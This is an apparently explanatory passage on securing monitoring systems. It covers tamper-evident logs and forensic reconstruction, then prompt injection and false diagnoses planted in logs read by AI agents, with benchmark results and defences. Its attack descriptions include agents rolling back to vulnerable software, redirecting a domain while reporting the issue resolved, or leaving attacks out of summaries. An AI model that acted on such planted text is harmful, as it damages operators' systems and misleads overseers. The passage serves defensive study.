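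As with the pipe meters, the number of break-ins matters more than the number of sensors. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the smallest number of components an adversary must compromise as an indication of how likely an attack is. The reasoning that led to 2s sensors also applies to groups of sensors. To tolerate a break-in at one component, the monitor must be able to determine the state even after losing every sensor behind any two components.

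Adding gauges can make a system easier to mislead. If three gauges each have their own controller and one controller is compromised, the other two can outvote it. But if a utility adds two more gauges to the compromised controller, that controller supplies three of the five readings and always has a majority. The monitor can avoid this by taking the median reading from each controller, then the median of those three results.

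Some tests of whether sensors are independent need only a maintenance shutdown. Technicians can switch off one controller, network switch or power supply and see which readings disappear. If two supposedly independent gauges stop reporting, they both depend on the part that was switched off. This test won't reveal a shared supplier or a calibration error. A second technician can look for a calibration error by checking one of the gauges with a different reference instrument.

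Maintenance records can also help show whether sensors fail independently. If two gauges were each faulty on 10 of the last 1,000 days and their faults were independent, the expected number of shared faulty days would be 0.1. Three shared days would strongly suggest a common cause. But a record with no shared days is little evidence about attacks, because an attacker may use a connection between the gauges that has never caused a shared fault. A better test is to give hired attackers the access that one stolen password would provide, on a copy of the system or during a shutdown, and count how many readings they can change.

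## Logs as evidence after a break-in

Hired attackers can tell the utility which readings they changed, but after a real attack, investigators have to work this out from logs, which are often stored on a machine the attackers controlled. If the water tank overflows, a log may be the only evidence of who raised the alarm threshold and when.

An attacker can falsify a log in three ways:

- Cause a misleading event that the log records faithfully. If someone holds the gauge at 1.5 m, the historian correctly stores that it received 1.5 m. If someone uses an engineer's stolen password, the log correctly shows a login by the engineer's account.
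- Suppress or alter entries as the machine makes them, for instance by switching off the logging program or removing entries from memory before they reach the disk.
- Delete or rewrite entries that the machine stored earlier.

| Falsification | Defences |
|---|---|
| Misleading event | Other evidence of the same event, such as a second gauge or the engineer's whereabouts |
| Entry suppressed or altered as the machine makes it | Immediate tagging, fast transfer to another machine, a separate recorder |
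| Entry deleted or rewritten later | Forward-secure tags, hash trees, storage that accepts only new entries |

### A new key for every entry

A machine can tag each log entry with a secret key. But if the key stays on the machine, an intruder who takes over can use it to tag a rewritten log. Forward-secure logging avoids this by replacing the key after every entry. Bellare and Yee defined the property in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to achieve it that takes little computation, for machines that an attacker might capture.

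*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes the method in full. The method relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short number. Anyone can compute the number from the data, but there is no practical way to recover the data from the number.

The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₁. For each entry Dⱼ, the logging machine does the following:

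1. It hashes the entry together with the previous hash: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ). Each hash therefore depends on all the entries so far.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a tag for Yⱼ.
3. It derives the next key: Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ.

The full design also encrypts each entry, so that an intruder can't read the earlier ones.

Suppose a log has five entries, and an intruder takes control just after the third. The machine has already erased A₃, and the intruder finds A₄ in memory.

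| Entry | Contents | Key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1.50 m | A₁, erased | Verifiable |
| 2 | Engineer's account logs in from an unfamiliar address | A₂, erased | Verifiable |
| 3 | The account installs a program | A₃, erased | Verifiable |
| 4 | Level 1.50 m | A₄, in the intruder's hands | Forgeable |
| 5 | Level 1.50 m | A₅, which the intruder can derive | Forgeable |

The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can recompute every key and check every tag. The intruder can't rewrite entries 1 to 3 undetected, because that would take keys the compromised machine has erased, and hashing A₄ gives only later keys. Entries 4 and 5 also pass the check, but that doesn't show they are genuine, because the intruder can compute a correct tag for any text in those two entries.

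Investigators have to date the break-in from other evidence, such as the unfamiliar address in entry 2, because the tags don't show where the reliable part of the log ends. If they date it too late, they will accept forged entries as genuine.

If the intruder removed only entry 2, the hash in entry 3 would no longer match, which would expose the intruder. Removing both entries is safer for the intruder, because entry 1 still has a correct hash and tag, and the log looks as if the machine lost power shortly after writing it. Tags on individual entries therefore don't protect the end of a log.

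Schneier and Kelsey address this by having a machine write a closing record and erase the key when it shuts its log properly. The intruder can't add a closing record after entry 1, because that requires A₂. A log without a closing record is therefore suspicious, though a real power cut would also leave the log without one. The two machines also exchange messages when a log starts, so the trusted machine can detect if the whole log disappears.

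Nitro, a newer system described in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), protects the end of the log differently, by keeping one running tag in memory that covers all entries so far. An intruder who breaks in after three entries finds the tag for all three but can't recover the tag for entry 1 alone. Nitro also stores occasional copies of the tag to help an auditor find where tampering began. It encrypts them because an intruder could otherwise cut the log back to the point where a copy was saved and present that copy as the current tag. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stored its tags unencrypted and was open to this attack.

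### Short proofs from a hash tree

A chain of hashes is slow to check when an auditor needs only one entry. To confirm that entry 700,000 belongs to a log of a million entries, the auditor has to follow the chain through the 300,000 entries after it.

A hash tree shortens the work of checking a log. The machine hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, the proof that entry 3 belongs needs three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them with entry 3 and compares the result with the root. In a log of a million entries, the proof for one entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

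These proofs are reliable only if the auditor has a genuine copy of the root. An intruder who can replace the root can build a new tree from altered entries, so somebody else has to keep a copy. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses hash trees this way. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in its cloud service, supplies hashes for checking its logs. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, points out that customers have to trust Amazon as the operator, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

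Schneier and Kelsey describe an extension in which two logging machines exchange their latest chain hashes, and each enters the other's in its own log. An intruder who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the other as well to hide the change.

Forward-secure keys can't stop a dishonest employee at the trusted machine from forging the whole log, because that machine holds A₁. A copy of the hash tree's root held by an outsider protects against this. Rewriting the tree takes no secret key, but the new root won't match the outsider's copy. That copy doesn't cover entries added since it was made, so a system may need both forward-secure keys and outside copies of the root.

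### What a passed check leaves open

A tamper-evident log can pass every check and still not show what happened. If a tank overflows, for example, the gauge may have sent false readings, which the log stored and tagged correctly. The intruder may have written the entries after taking over the machine, or the machine may never have recorded the relevant event.

Every logging system leaves some events out. Nitro records 68 kinds of system call, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A variant, Nitro-R, discards an entry before tagging it if the same program made the same request within the past second. This saves space, but investigators can't tell from the log how often the program made the request.

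Logging systems also lose entries when they can't keep up. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, an older tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, depending on the task, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. In some older designs, one lost entry makes it impossible to verify the entries after it, so an overload can look like an attack.

A failed check shows that someone or something changed the log, but the original entries may be impossible to recover. Mishra and Sekar note in *Sealing the Window* that analysts who don't know what the intruder touched have to assume the whole machine is compromised, including the operating system and all its data.

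They see deterrence as the main benefit of tamper evidence. An intruder who leaves the log entries alone may go unnoticed, because nobody reads them, but will be caught after deleting any. The abstract of Custos, a system in which the computers on a network audit one another's logs, describes the same dilemma. Investigators who stop once the logs pass the tamper check could therefore miss evidence the intruder left in them.

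### The gap before an entry is safe

In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) found that events on a Linux computer wait in memory for 25 to 250 milliseconds before the logging program records them. An intruder who gains full control within that time can remove the entries that describe the break-in. In the five-entry example, entry 3 might never reach the log, and the other entries would still pass the check. Designers of earlier secure logs overlooked this because they assumed that events were stored securely as soon as they happened.

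Mishra and Sekar measured how fast an intruder can be. They took the three quickest of 15 published methods for gaining full control of a Linux machine. The methods needed 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, including the time to shut down the logging program. Common logging systems were much slower:

| Logging system | Condition | Time before an entry is safe |
|---|---|---|
| auditd and Sysdig | Busy | About 1 to 10 seconds |
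| eAudit | Busy | Close to 100 milliseconds |
| eAudit | Nearly idle | About 10 seconds on average, sometimes close to 100 |
| WinSeal, Mishra and Sekar's own | Various loads | 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, always under 10 |

Surprisingly, log entries can wait a long time in eAudit's buffers when a machine is quiet, because some processor cores do nothing for long periods. Each core has its own buffer, and only that core empties it. This could matter in a waterworks, where a server may have little to do at night.

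One remedy is to tag each event before it enters the waiting area. An intruder can still delete the event, but the deletion will be detectable. KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues built, tags events this way and adds 340 nanoseconds to each one. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports that KennyLoggings slowed demanding programs by 8% to 11%.

Mishra and Sekar measured much larger slowdowns. In their tests, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made programs take several times as long on one core, and on eight cores the extra time reached about 3,000%. They also measured slowdowns near 10% with the original studies' lighter workloads, so the results don't conflict. One of those workloads involved about 4,000 events a second, while Mishra and Sekar's tests could involve hundreds of thousands. Their figures are a better guide for a busy server, and the original ones may be realistic for a small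 control-room computer.

The older systems are slow partly because the cores have to take turns computing tags. Nitro gives each core its own key and running tag. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better in everyday use. Nitro also runs on an unmodified Linux kernel, whereas KennyLoggings needs a specific 2018 version.

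WinSeal tags log entries and quickly sends them to a remote server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones. The transfer system, including eAudit's own overhead, adds 9.5% to running time, and tags bring the total to 15%. Each tag depends on the entry's number, not on the entry before it, so the other entries can still be checked if one is lost. The delay is usually at most 5 milliseconds, which is shorter than the fastest break-in that Mishra and Sekar tested, but it occasionally reaches nearly 10 milliseconds, long enough for that break-in to finish first.

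The short delay also depends on the network. If the connection drops for half a second, half a second of entries stays on the machine, where an intruder can delete them. The adversary in *ICS-Sniper*, who controlled a router and could block encrypted messages, could cause this deliberately. The tags would reveal the deletion but could not restore the entries.

Special hardware can narrow the gap without a network. Mishra and Sekar describe a design with a dedicated storage device that only accepts additions. The design stores the most critical events before the computer proceeds and the rest within 15 milliseconds, but it also needs changes to the operating system. Schneier and Kelsey mention a simpler example, a printer that Cliff Stoll attached to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the record.

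A printer or remote server that stores log entries cannot check whether they are true. Once intruders control the logging machine, they can make it send false entries, and the printer or server keeps these along with the genuine ones. A separate recorder, such as a router that logs connections to the machine, may still produce true entries.

### Reasoning from gaps and contradictions

Investigators can learn something even from a damaged log. If its entries are numbered 4,811, 4,812 and 4,816, three are missing. The machine may have dropped them because it was overloaded, but that is unlikely if it was almost idle and an unfamiliar login had just occurred. The numbers are useful only if the tags cover them, since an intruder could otherwise renumber the remaining entries.

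Missing routine messages are also evidence. If the tank's controller reports every minute and the log contains no reports between 02:05 and 02:20, the controller, the network or the log failed during that time. The absence of irregular events is weaker evidence. Suppose staff open a pumping station's door six times an hour on average, at random times. The probability of an hour without openings is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. At night, when hardly anyone comes, an hour without openings would be very weak evidence of a problem.

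A contradiction between two sources can reveal a problem that neither would show alone. For example, the data historian may show a pump switched off while the electricity meter shows that it ran for three hours. Investigators then have to work out which record the intruder could have changed. The log that exposed the false alarm on Taiwan's railway was useful because the student with the radio apparently had no access to it.

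The second source can be the computer's own memory. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can switch off a database's log, run a query and switch the log back on. Researchers who studied Oracle and MySQL databases found that queries leave repeatable patterns in memory, because the database has to process them there whether or not it logs them. An investigator can compare these patterns with the log, but needs a trustworthy copy of the memory, obtained from outside the database's control.

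### HunterAgent

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HunterAgent*, partly automated this work for ordinary computer networks. Their system tries to reconstruct the chain of events in an attack after the intruder has removed or altered some of the records. It fills a gap as follows:

1. A language model proposes a missing step, using a library of known attack patterns.
2. A conventional program looks for a surviving record that matches, such as a network connection with the right addresses at the right time. If it finds one, it marks the step as verified.
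3. If it finds none, it gives the step a cost. The cost rises if the step is unlike known attacks or if the delay before it is unusual. A step that comes before its own cause is ruled out.
4. When the total cost exceeds a limit, the search stops and reports insufficient evidence.

The researchers set the limit by removing single events from attack-free records and measuring how much effort it took to reconstruct them. The final report separates verified steps from inferred ones.

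They tested the system on four datasets, two of them from programmes run by DARPA, the US defence research agency:

| Dataset | Computers | Attacks | Events | How records were damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Transparent Computing | 17 | 14 | 38.5 million | By software, afterwards |
| DARPA OpTC | 32 | 11 | 24.7 million | By software, afterwards |
| ATLAS | 4 | 10 | 4.2 million | By software, afterwards |
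| APT-Eval-Trace, the researchers' own | 28 | 40 | 15.2 million | By hired attackers, during the attacks |

With 30% of the records suppressed, HunterAgent recovered 79% to 83% of the true links between events (recall), and 90% to 92% of the links it reported were correct (precision). SLEUTH, which follows only recorded links, had a precision of about 99% but recovered at most 31% of the true links. A language-model agent with the same search tools and no separate checker recovered nearly as many true links as HunterAgent, but more than half of the links it reported were wrong.

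The results were similar on all four datasets, which makes it less likely that the researchers' own dataset favoured their system. The paper's conclusion gives the system's lead over that agent as 28.4 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but the results table supports only 26.7.

The team then varied the damage to the OpTC records:

| Damage | Precision | Recall | Searches that reached the cost limit |
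|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of records removed | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% removed | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| 50% removed | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% removed | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% removed, forged network records added | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| The same, with 30% of one source's process records also dropped | 76.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |

When most records are missing, the system usually stops, as its designers intended. But with 70% of the records gone, 16% of the links it reported were wrong, and about one in eight reconstructed paths contained a step that the operating system would not allow. Given these errors, the designers are too generous when they describe the system as refusing to fabricate a chain of events.

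A gap in the logs makes HunterAgent more cautious, but a forged record that matches a proposed step removes the penalty for that step. HunterAgent can then mark a false step as verified, a label its designers consider good enough for a court. Forgeries amounting to only 5% of a machine's daily network records lowered precision by almost nine points, while the share of searches that reached the limit hardly changed.

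The experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. A newer model might propose better steps, but it wouldn't make a forged record easier to recognize in the second stage. None of the datasets comes from an industrial plant, so the experiments don't show how well the method would combine computer logs with readings from pumps and tanks.

HunterAgent also needs at least one relevant source that survives and that the intruder doesn't control. An intruder who controls the operating system's core can erase several kinds of local record at once. If no outside source, such as a router's log, covers the missing events, HunterAgent can't verify its proposals and should report insufficient evidence.

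## Language models that read logs and act on them

An outsider can put false text in a log without breaking into the machine that writes it. If someone requests a web page that doesn't exist, the server usually records the address exactly as that person wrote it. After a failed login, the log often contains whatever the person typed as a user name. Programmers record these details on purpose, because engineers need them to work out why requests failed.

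*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes the logs of cloud services as "partly adversary authored". A tamper-evident log preserves text written by an attacker as faithfully as any other entry.

Conventional programs normally treat this text as data. A program that counts failed logins adds one to the count whether the user name is "anna" or three full sentences. One exception was Log4j, a widely used logging library. In 2021 researchers found that it could fetch and run outside code named in a logged message, and its maintainers removed the feature responsible. A language model can't be fixed by removing a feature like this, because it receives the engineer's request and the log entries as one stream of text and has to interpret both.

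Companies now use language models to investigate failures in computer systems and sometimes to repair them. A model that can call tools, for example to search logs or run commands, is called an agent.

### False diagnoses and embedded instructions

Suppose the waterworks has an agent that reads logs and can change settings. An outsider types a long text into the user-name box of the utility's public login page, and the agent later reads it in the log. The text could mislead the agent in two ways:

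- It could state falsely that the tank's level gauge reads a metre too high. The agent accepts this diagnosis and raises the alarm threshold to compensate.
- It could tell the agent to raise the threshold. The agent obeys, whatever the evidence about the gauge.

Only the false diagnosis is a trust-based attack, while the instruction is a prompt injection.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in logs, but this doesn't protect it from false diagnoses, because it has to draw conclusions from log entries to find faults. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, made a similar distinction about another exploit. He agreed with a reader that it wasn't a typical prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction, and called it a "confused environment attack".

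Genuine error messages often name a cause and suggest a remedy, so when an agent carries out a false remedy, it can be hard to tell whether the agent obeyed the text or was persuaded by it.

### Agents that repair computer systems

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested false diagnoses on repair agents. Their simulated attacker had no special access and did not know how the system worked internally. To get its text into the records, it sent requests that failed. These failures set off the alert that brought in the agent, although nothing was wrong with the system. The text gave a plausible cause for the failures and a harmful remedy, such as returning to an old software version with known security flaws.

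The researchers used three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two language models and three harmful remedies. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials.

The rate was 97% for the social network and 82% for the hotel service. In the hotel service, text from outsiders reached the records only in web addresses, where encoding garbled it. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, from 2025, which more often detected that the text did not belong in a log.

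In the setup that was easiest to attack, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections. None succeeded, and in just over half the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. This comparison is good evidence that resistance to familiar injections doesn't protect an agent from false diagnoses. It doesn't isolate the effect of a false statement, though, because the false diagnoses that succeeded also worded the remedy as an action to take.

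The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in its explanation. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such true details would make a human reviewer more likely to accept the diagnosis, but they didn't test this on people.

### Eight models compared

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 with 42 inputs in five kinds of cloud log. Thirty-two inputs contained a planted command, and ten were ordinary logs for comparison. Each model handled each input five times, under a prompt that allowed it to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted the models' commands, so none took effect.

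Shah counted how often a model's first dangerous command was the planted one, word for word, and how often it issued any dangerous command at all:

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
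| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the trials with planted text and in none with ordinary logs. The planted text apparently changed its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands no more often with planted text than with ordinary logs, though some were the planted ones. Both comparisons are rough because they rest on only ten ordinary inputs. Shah also identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, so some may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

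Llama's 86.2% partly reflects a general tendency to run commands that appear in logs. Some of the ordinary inputs were reports of resolved incidents that listed steps engineers had already taken. Shah points out that an agent that repeats such steps is dangerous even without an attacker.

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and the two Claude models from early 2026. The newer models mostly did better, but Gemini did no better than GPT-4o. Recognizing an attack didn't guarantee a safe response. Gemini identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, but it still issued the rest, which would have changed a live setting.

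A demonstration in August 2026 suggests that a fixed set of inputs can make newer agents look safer than they are. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the security company Tenet put instructions in web requests to a site behind a firewall. The firewall blocked the requests and logged them word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review the blocked requests, the agent redirected the organization's web domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved.

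Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten in its own laboratory test, but the company sells protection against such attacks. Still, it describes revising its text when an agent refused, as a determined attacker would, whereas Shah's inputs stayed the same throughout.

The security company Eye Security found that the agent OpenClaw copied text from outside requests unchanged into logs that it might later read while troubleshooting. In the company's sandbox test, OpenClaw flagged the planted text as a prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw before Eye Security published its findings.

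### Attacks missing from summaries

A model without any tools can still mislead the people who rely on it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, synthetic records of web and network activity. The model had to classify each record as harmless or malicious, summarize it, or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on each of the three tasks, with 120 malicious and 80 harmless records for each of the 48 combinations.

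Direct orders to disregard earlier instructions never made the model classify a malicious record as harmless, but false claims of authority, such as text that appeared to come from a security manager, did so in 68% of cases when there was no defence. Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict corrupted 96% of summaries. These summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called the record harmless, so a check for false "harmless" labels would have missed nearly all of them.

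The average success rate over all tasks and texts fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the best one. The average understates the risk, because it includes kinds of text that hardly ever worked and that an attacker wouldn't choose. The most successful kind of text in each condition gives a better idea of what an attacker could achieve:

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
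|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed choices | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Such findings can go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simple simulation of a model from earlier research predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended classification test, but the real rate was zero. Their own figures come from a single old model and may not describe a newer one any better.

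*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them written by a simulated attacker. The attacker tried to hide activity, cause false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Attacks on three commercially deployed models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Input filters, stricter prompts and output checks together reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

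An 8.4% success rate is still a problem when attempts take almost no effort. If attempts succeeded independently, eight of them would give the attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success. Repeating the same text would probably raise the chance less than this, but an attacker can also vary the text.

### Filtering or replacing outsider text

Input filters missed most attacks in both tests of agents. Pasquini and colleagues applied filters from Microsoft and Meta to every line their agents received, and both missed all the false diagnoses. A third filter, DataSentinel, missed 85%. In *LogJack*, Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 planted commands and Google's flagged none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Shah attributes this to planted text looking ordinary among real timestamps and error codes.

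Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend watching for tool output that changes from data into instructions. This may catch an embedded command, but probably not a false statement about a gauge, which has the same form as a true one.

A more reliable defence is to keep the outsider's words away from the model. AIOpsShield, which Pasquini and colleagues designed, does this in two stages:

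1. Before the agent goes into service, the software sends harmless marker text to every input it can find and searches the records for the marker. This shows which fields outsiders can write to.
2. In operation, it replaces the contents of those fields with labels. A failed login might appear as "User#12 is not registered". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed 40 times.

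When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. AIOpsShield blocks false diagnoses as well as instructions, because the agent sees neither. It protects only the fields found in the first stage, but defenders can find these more easily than attackers because they can read the application's source code, which attackers usually can't.

The evidence that AIOpsShield doesn't hinder agents is weaker. Pasquini and colleagues had an agent attempt 12 fault-finding tasks three times each, both with and without AIOpsShield. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm. All 12 involved either a wrong port setting or a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without reading text written by outsiders. If an application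 crashed whenever a user name contained an apostrophe, AIOpsShield would hide the cause by replacing the name with a label such as "User#12".

The loss is greater in security work, where the outsider's text may be the main evidence of an attack. Replacing a malicious web address with a label would hide the attack the model was supposed to find.

AIOpsShield also leaves true but misleading events in the log. An outsider can still send hundreds of failing requests, and an agent that sees only labels may conclude that the site is broken.

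*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a system that shows the model only sample lines from a log. The model uses them to work out the log's format and writes a program that searches the whole log. The program, rather than the model, then handles most of the outsider's text, and treats it as data. The samples may still contain planted text, so the paper suggests removing suspicious content from them, having a person review the program when the logs are critical, or comparing the results of several generated programs.

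### From Biba's rule to agents that track sources

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at MITRE, described a rule for computers that hold data of varying reliability. Every process and piece of data has an integrity level. A process may not read data below its own level, which protects it from false input, or write to data above that level, which stops it from corrupting reliable data.

Applying the rule strictly at the waterworks keeps the agent safe but prevents it from doing its job. The agent needs a high integrity level because it can change alarm thresholds. The log it is supposed to investigate has a low level because it contains outsiders' text, so the agent can't read it.

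Biba also described a more flexible version, in which a process may read anything but drops to the level of the least reliable data it has read. Under this version, the agent could read the log but would then lose the right to change thresholds.

The levels can apply to parts of a log entry. In a record of a failed login, the server supplies the time and the outsider supplies the user name. Manivannan and Alharthi propose this kind of division for an agent that investigates intruders in decoy storage, which has no legitimate users. Their agent groups events into sessions using only the fields that the cloud provider supplies. They also propose limiting the length of outsider-written text and marking it as data before the model sees it. Their prototype doesn't do this yet, but they consider it necessary before production use. None of the six earlier systems they compared with theirs treated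 logs as untrusted.

Recent agent designs apply similar rules to individual values. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
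4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those sources against a policy written in advance.

An instruction planted in the log reaches only the second model, which can't act on it. A false statement in the log can still make that model return a wrong value, such as a report that the gauge reads a metre too high. That value is labelled as coming from the log, so the policy can block any change to an alarm threshold that relies on it, but the diagnosis remains wrong.

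FIDES, a design that Microsoft researchers published in the same year, also tracks integrity labels and can hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work. A second model can read the text and answer in a restricted form. If the second model can only choose between "gauge", "flow meter", "controller" and "network", an embedded instruction can't reach the planning model, but an outsider may still influence which of the four it chooses. This influence seems to matter, since planted text still corrupted up to a third of GPT-4o-mini's classifications when its answers were limited to fixed choices.

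Such designs work best when someone can plan the task before reading the data. A diagnosis is harder to plan, because an engineer often doesn't know which log to read third until they have read the first two. For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues argue that CaMeL and similar defences don't carry over easily to open-ended work such as finding the cause of a failure.

Labels also have to stay attached when one agent passes its conclusions to another. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, an agent read a crafted error report, adopted the false remedy in it, and passed the remedy to a programming agent, which trusted the first agent and ran the attacker's code. If the remedy had been labelled as coming from an outsider's report, the second agent's software could have refused to run it.

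### Limiting what the agent may do

An agent has to read untrusted text to investigate a log, so restrictions have to apply to what it does afterwards. Telling an agent not to act is weaker than removing its ability to do so. When Shah told the models to report problems without fixing them, most stopped issuing planted commands, but Llama still issued them in 30% of trials. An agent with no tool for changing settings can't change them, whatever it reads, though it can still report a false diagnosis to someone who can.

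Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, argue that each increase in an agent's authority should come with stronger independent checks and a way to undo its changes. They found fairly strong evidence that agents can retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less evidence that they can safely change systems. For the waterworks agent, the rules after it has read outsider text might look like this:

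| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read another gauge | Allowed |
| Report a suspected fault | Allowed, with the source of the suspicion marked |
| Restart the historian | Allowed if a separate program confirms that it has stopped |
| Raise the alarm threshold | A person must first check the water level without relying on the log |

Even read access needs some limits, because an agent that can request any web address could send confidential data to an outsider as part of the address.

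*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that restricts each agent to permitted actions and isolates it from other systems. In tests, each run ended with a verified change or a recorded failure after a limited number of attempts. An ordinary program can enforce such limits, so they don't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

A person who reads only the agent's summary before approving a harmful change may be misled by the same false log entry that misled the agent. The person needs to see the original entry, with the outsider's words marked, and preferably some evidence that the outsider couldn't have written. Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to agree without checking, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that could do serious damage.

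Actions that look cautious need evidence too. According to Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, a security vendor's summary of a research paper, planted text can make incident-response agents shut down or isolate systems too early. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the waterworks, an outsider could plant a false overflow report that makes the agent close the tank's inlet, eventually leaving customers without water. The agent's software could require a fresh reading from the level gauge before closing the inlet, because someone typing into a login page can't change that reading.

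## How much a monitor should trust its inputs

An outsider typing into a login page can't change the level gauge's reading, but an adversary with better access might. A new reading is still evidence of the true level, but weaker evidence than the gauge's accuracy suggests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much weight the reading should get.

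The rule is simplest with odds. A 20% chance of an overflow means odds of 4 to 1 that the tank is safe. New evidence multiplies these odds by a factor:

factor = (chance of this evidence if the tank is safe) ÷ (chance of this evidence if it is about to overflow)

Suppose the gauge shows only "all well" or "alarm". If the tank is about to overflow, the gauge wrongly shows "all well" 1 time in 1,000. If the tank is safe, it correctly shows "all well" 99 times in 100. An "all well" reading therefore multiplies the odds that the tank is safe by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Odds of 4 to 1 become 3,960 to 1, and the chance of an overflow falls from 20% to about 0.025%.

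### How a small chance of forgery limits a reading

Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an adversary has compromised the gauge and makes it show "all well" whatever the actual level. In 100,000 hazards, the adversary causes 1,000 false readings of "all well" and the gauge's own errors cause only 99, so the factor drops from 990 to about 90.

A better gauge hardly helps, because even a perfect one would show "all well" in 1 hazard out of 100, so the factor can't rise above 100. The table shows this case and several others, with the gauges' ordinary errors treated as independent.

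| Case | Chance of "all well" if safe | Chance of "all well" if not | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge, no adversary | 0.99 | 0.001 | 990 |
| One gauge, 1% chance of compromise | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9901 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099 | About 90 |
| Perfect gauge, 1% chance of compromise | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Two gauges, compromised independently | 0.9901² = 0.9803 | 0.01099² = 0.000121 | About 8,100 |
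| Two gauges, always compromised together | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99² = 0.9803 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.010001 | About 98 |
| One gauge, 1 hazard in 11 is an attack with forged readings | 0.99 | 1/11 + 10/11 × 0.001 = 0.0918 | About 11 |

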